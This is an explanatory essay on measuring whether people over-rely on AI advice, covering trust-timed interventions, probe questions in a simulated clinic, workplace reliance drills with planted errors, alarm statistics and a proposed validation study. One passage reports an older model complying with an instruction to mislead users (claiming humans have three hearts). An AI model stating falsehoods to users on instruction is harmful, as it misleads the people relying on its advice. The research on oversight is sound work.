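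Trust can also rise while people check as much as before, as it did in the life-support experiments. Srinivasan and Thomason note that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user.

Participants' trust ratings helped with timing an intervention. When participants rated their trust above 8, the AI presented reasons why its answer might be wrong. This reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23% in the main experiments. In a smaller test with a real language model, participants with high trust accepted 42.4% of wrong advice with such adjustments and 56.4% without them. A forced ten-second pause also reduced over-reliance. An employer could use trust ratings to time interventions without treating them as evidence that anyone has stopped checking.

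People would have to keep rating their trust, however, and if a rating of 9 brings a ten-second delay, those in a hurry will soon learn to enter 8. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways to infer trust from the interaction instead, such as how often the AI had recently been right. They tested how well each found moments of high or low trust in 900 interactions. None scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed moments and false alarms.

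### Probe questions in a simulated clinic

Researchers can test directly whether someone will accept an error by giving them wrong advice where accepting it does no harm. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) did this with "probe questions", which deliberately came with wrong AI advice. Participants played a doctor who had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as possible. Each alien was a logic puzzle with its own rules for choosing a medicine, so participants couldn't draw on medical knowledge.

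In the first experiment, with 147 people, every fourth puzzle in the first ten minutes was a probe, starting with the third. The researchers split participants in half by how often they followed advice that was wrong or not the best available, and used the probes to predict which half each person was in. After two probes, which took about six minutes, the prediction was right for 92% of people, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

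Easy probes worked better than hard ones. This fits the idea of critical engagement, since an error that most people could catch is a better test of attention than one that almost everybody would miss. Response time, general willingness to follow the AI and personality traits did not improve the prediction once the model included the probe results.

The 92% is weaker evidence of prediction than it seems. The introduction describes the outcome as over-reliance on later trials, but the methods section bases it on all questions in the first half of the session, apparently including the probes. At the reported pace, a participant would have answered about 13 puzzles in that half. About three would have been probes and perhaps three others would have come with imperfect advice, so the probes may account for around half of the outcome they were meant to predict.

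Even without this overlap, the result would cover only a few minutes of one task. Swaroop and colleagues expect a person's tendency to over-rely to depend on the task, so a system would have to relearn it for each new one. Their second experiment suggests that the tendency also depends on how the advice is presented. Among people classed as less prone to over-reliance from two probes, those who moved to a personalised mix of formats followed 41% of the wrong advice, compared with 18% for those who continued to see a random mix.

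That experiment, with 526 people, tested whether the probes could improve assistance. For people classed as over-reliant, the personalised version hid the AI's advice whenever the AI was uncertain. Over-reliant people were 3 percentage points more accurate than the AI with this version, but 3 to 10 points less accurate than the AI with the other versions. Across all participants, personalisation made no significant difference.

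In this simulation, the AI was uncertain exactly when it was wrong, so hiding uncertain advice removed the plainly wrong answers. The over-reliant group's gain therefore does not mean that they checked more carefully. No real system's uncertainty matches its errors as closely as the simulated AI's did. The experiment shows what someone could do with a good estimate of a person's over-reliance and a nearly perfect estimate of when the AI would fail.

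### Reliance drills in real work

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes moving such tests into the workplace. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly makes its AI system give worse advice and sees whether staff notice. Before the drill, it decides how serious a mistake must be to count and assesses the risks. Afterwards, it checks for harm and helps staff who missed the error. The paper reports no drills with real staff.

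Its main example is an AI assistant that drafts doctors' replies to patients' emails. Once in every thousand drafts, the assistant would include a small but important medical mistake. A doctor who tried to send the email unchanged would fail the drill, and the system would block the message and immediately tell the doctor about the mistake. Doctors could suspend drills when an urgent case came in. If many doctors failed, the organisation could offer training.

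The most serious objection is that a planted error might hurt someone. Blocking the email protects the patient who would have received it, but a doctor might remember the false information and repeat it by phone. Whoever runs the drill should therefore correct every planted error, including those the doctor deleted without comment. Hunter and colleagues accept that some settings, such as nuclear command and control, are too dangerous for any drill in live work. They recommend a separate training environment there, although it is less realistic.

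Drills also require deception. Hunter and colleagues compare them to phishing simulations, in which companies send their own employees fake scam emails. The comparison is helpful, but a drill corrupts a tool that the employer has told staff to use, whereas a scam email pretends to come from someone they have reason to doubt. An organisation can reduce the deception by telling staff about the drills in advance and asking them to agree, while keeping the timing secret. People who know about the drills may check more than they otherwise would, which is good for safety but makes the results a poor guide to how they behaved before.

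Hunter and colleagues also warn that constant testing could make staff anxious, that some might start to reject good advice, and that others might switch to AI systems without drills. Switching would be especially damaging because the organisation would see fewer failures but could no longer observe that work.

An organisation should score false alarms as well as caught errors, to discourage people from rejecting everything. Peh and colleagues place true but surprising statements beside the errors and require candidates to leave the true ones alone. Someone who deletes everything odd might catch nine out of ten errors but also remove six out of ten true statements. Peh and colleagues also do not reward speed, because a person who sends the AI's output unread will always finish first.

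Planting the error also takes care, because a model may refuse to state a falsehood. Hunter and colleagues suggest instructing the AI to mislead the user, and give an example in which an older model, GPT-4o mini, complies and explains that humans have three hearts. But when Peh and colleagues instructed a current model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, it refused all five times. They now have the model write an honest draft, then insert the error with separate code. Their evidence that the scoring works comes from simulated candidates, so it does not yet show how well the test measures people.

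Hunter and colleagues outline a trial to test whether drills reduce over-reliance. About 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work alone, one would have AI advice, and one would have the same advice plus one or two early drills with feedback. The unaided group is a strength of the design because it would show which questions people answer better without the AI. But the trial is only a proposal, and an hour is too short to reveal a gradual decline in checking.

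### How many planted errors an alarm needs

Even careful people miss some errors, so a single miss is weak evidence that someone is checking less. Suppose an employer plants ten errors of similar difficulty and raises an alarm if someone catches six or fewer. The alarm would be raised 83% of the time for a person whose true catch rate has fallen to 50%, and 12% of the time for a person with a catch rate of 80%. The table also shows an intermediate case and a test with 20 errors.

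| True catch rate | Ten errors, alarm at six or fewer catches | Twenty errors, alarm at 13 or fewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 9% |
| 70% | 35% | 39% |
| 50% | 83% | 94% |

The short test detects a collapse in checking fairly well but often misses a modest decline. Repeating it also produces more false alarms. If the employer runs it every three months, 40% of the people whose catch rate stays at 80% will trigger at least one alarm in a year.

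At a natural error rate of 2%, it takes about 500 tasks for ten real errors to appear. Planting an error in one task out of ten would produce ten in about 100 tasks, but the advice would then be wrong about 12% of the time instead of 2%. Anyone who noticed would have good reason to check more, so the employer would be measuring how people treat an unreliable system.

The rate in the doctors' email example, one planted error per thousand drafts, has the opposite drawback. A doctor who handles 50 drafts a day would need 200 working days to see ten planted errors. Such rare drills could measure checking across a large department, whose doctors together would see many more, but they could not show in time that one doctor had stopped reading the drafts.

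A planted error reveals a failure only after someone accepts it, although the failure need not harm anybody. Planted errors are more useful for testing measures meant to detect over-reliance sooner. If recall questions or scored attempts detect its onset, changes in people's results should predict who will later miss planted errors.

### Screening 1,000 users

Even a fairly accurate indicator would accuse many people wrongly if few users are declining. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are, and that the indicator has a sensitivity of 70%, meaning that it flags 70% of those who are declining. Suppose also that it gives a false alarm for 10% of the rest:

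| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Not declining | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Only 44% of the flagged users are checking less than before. If just 20 users in 1,000 were checking less, the same indicator would flag 14 of them and 98 others, so seven out of eight flags would be wrong.

The employer could reduce false alarms by giving the 160 flagged users the ten-error test described above. If the 70 declining users catch 50% of planted errors on average and the other 90 catch 80%, and mistakes in the two measures are independent, the test would flag about 58 of the 70 and about 11 of the 90. Most people flagged twice would then be declining, and the 840 users who weren't flagged at first would never see a planted error. Independence is doubtful, though, because someone who is busy may both open few sources and miss planted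 errors.

The response to a flag should depend on how much harm it would do if the flag were wrong. An unneeded reminder to open the source wastes a few seconds. A poor performance review is much worse, and with so many false alarms it would often go to someone who was working well.

Measuring how often people check AI advice can become surveillance, because the software may have to record what they open, type and delete all day. An employer can collect less by logging only whether someone opened the source behind an accepted answer. It can also show managers only team results, while letting each person see their own. People who know the record can't be used against them also have less reason to open sources just to appear careful.

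### A study that could validate an indicator

To validate an indicator, researchers would have to follow people long enough for their checking to change and then find out whether those people miss more errors. The study would need a task with known sources, such as checking AI-written summaries of contracts against the contracts.

For example, 300 people might do this work for six months. The researchers would randomly assign 200 of them to work with an AI system and 100 to write the summaries unaided. They would keep the same version of the AI throughout and have experts establish its error rate. The schedule for the people with AI might look like this:

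| Period | Work | What the researchers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–2 | Summaries with ten seeded errors, and a short test without AI | Each person's baseline for checking, catching errors and unaided skill |
| Weeks 3–20 | Ordinary summaries | Process measures on every task, with occasional recall questions |
| Weeks 21–24 | New kinds of contract, with ten seeded errors and some surprising true statements | Errors caught and true statements wrongly changed |
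| Weeks 25–26 | A test without AI, then summaries with an instruction to look for errors | Whether people can still find errors when they try |

The study would mainly test whether changes in a person's process measures during weeks 3 to 20 predict how many errors they catch in weeks 21 to 24, after adjusting for how many they caught at the start. A good indicator would not flag someone who opens fewer sources but catches as many errors as before. The last two weeks would help to distinguish a habit of checking less from a loss of skill.

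The unaided group would show how often people make the same mistakes without advice. The group would also take the tests without AI, so the researchers could see whether skill changes simply because people practise the task or tire of it.

Ten seeded errors per period are too few to measure one person's decline reliably, but they are enough to test an indicator across many people. If someone's true catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, the standard error of the measured fall is 20 percentage points, as large as the fall. For the average of 100 such people, the standard error is 2 points. The researchers could therefore use half of the 200 people to choose an indicator and its alarm threshold, then test that choice on the other half.

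The errors in the first two weeks might make people more careful, as an early failure did in the life-support experiments. To measure this, the researchers could leave out these errors for a random quarter of the people with AI. This group would have no initial catch rate, but comparing its checking in the following weeks with that of the other people with AI would show how much the early errors had changed their checking.

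All participants would agree at the start that some of the advice might be deliberately wrong, and the researchers would correct every seeded error before anyone used the summary. To test for gaming, the researchers could tell a random half of the participants, in the last weeks of ordinary work, which measure the study uses and offer them a bonus for a good score. If those people opened more sources but caught no more errors than the others, an employer could not safely use the measure to assess staff.
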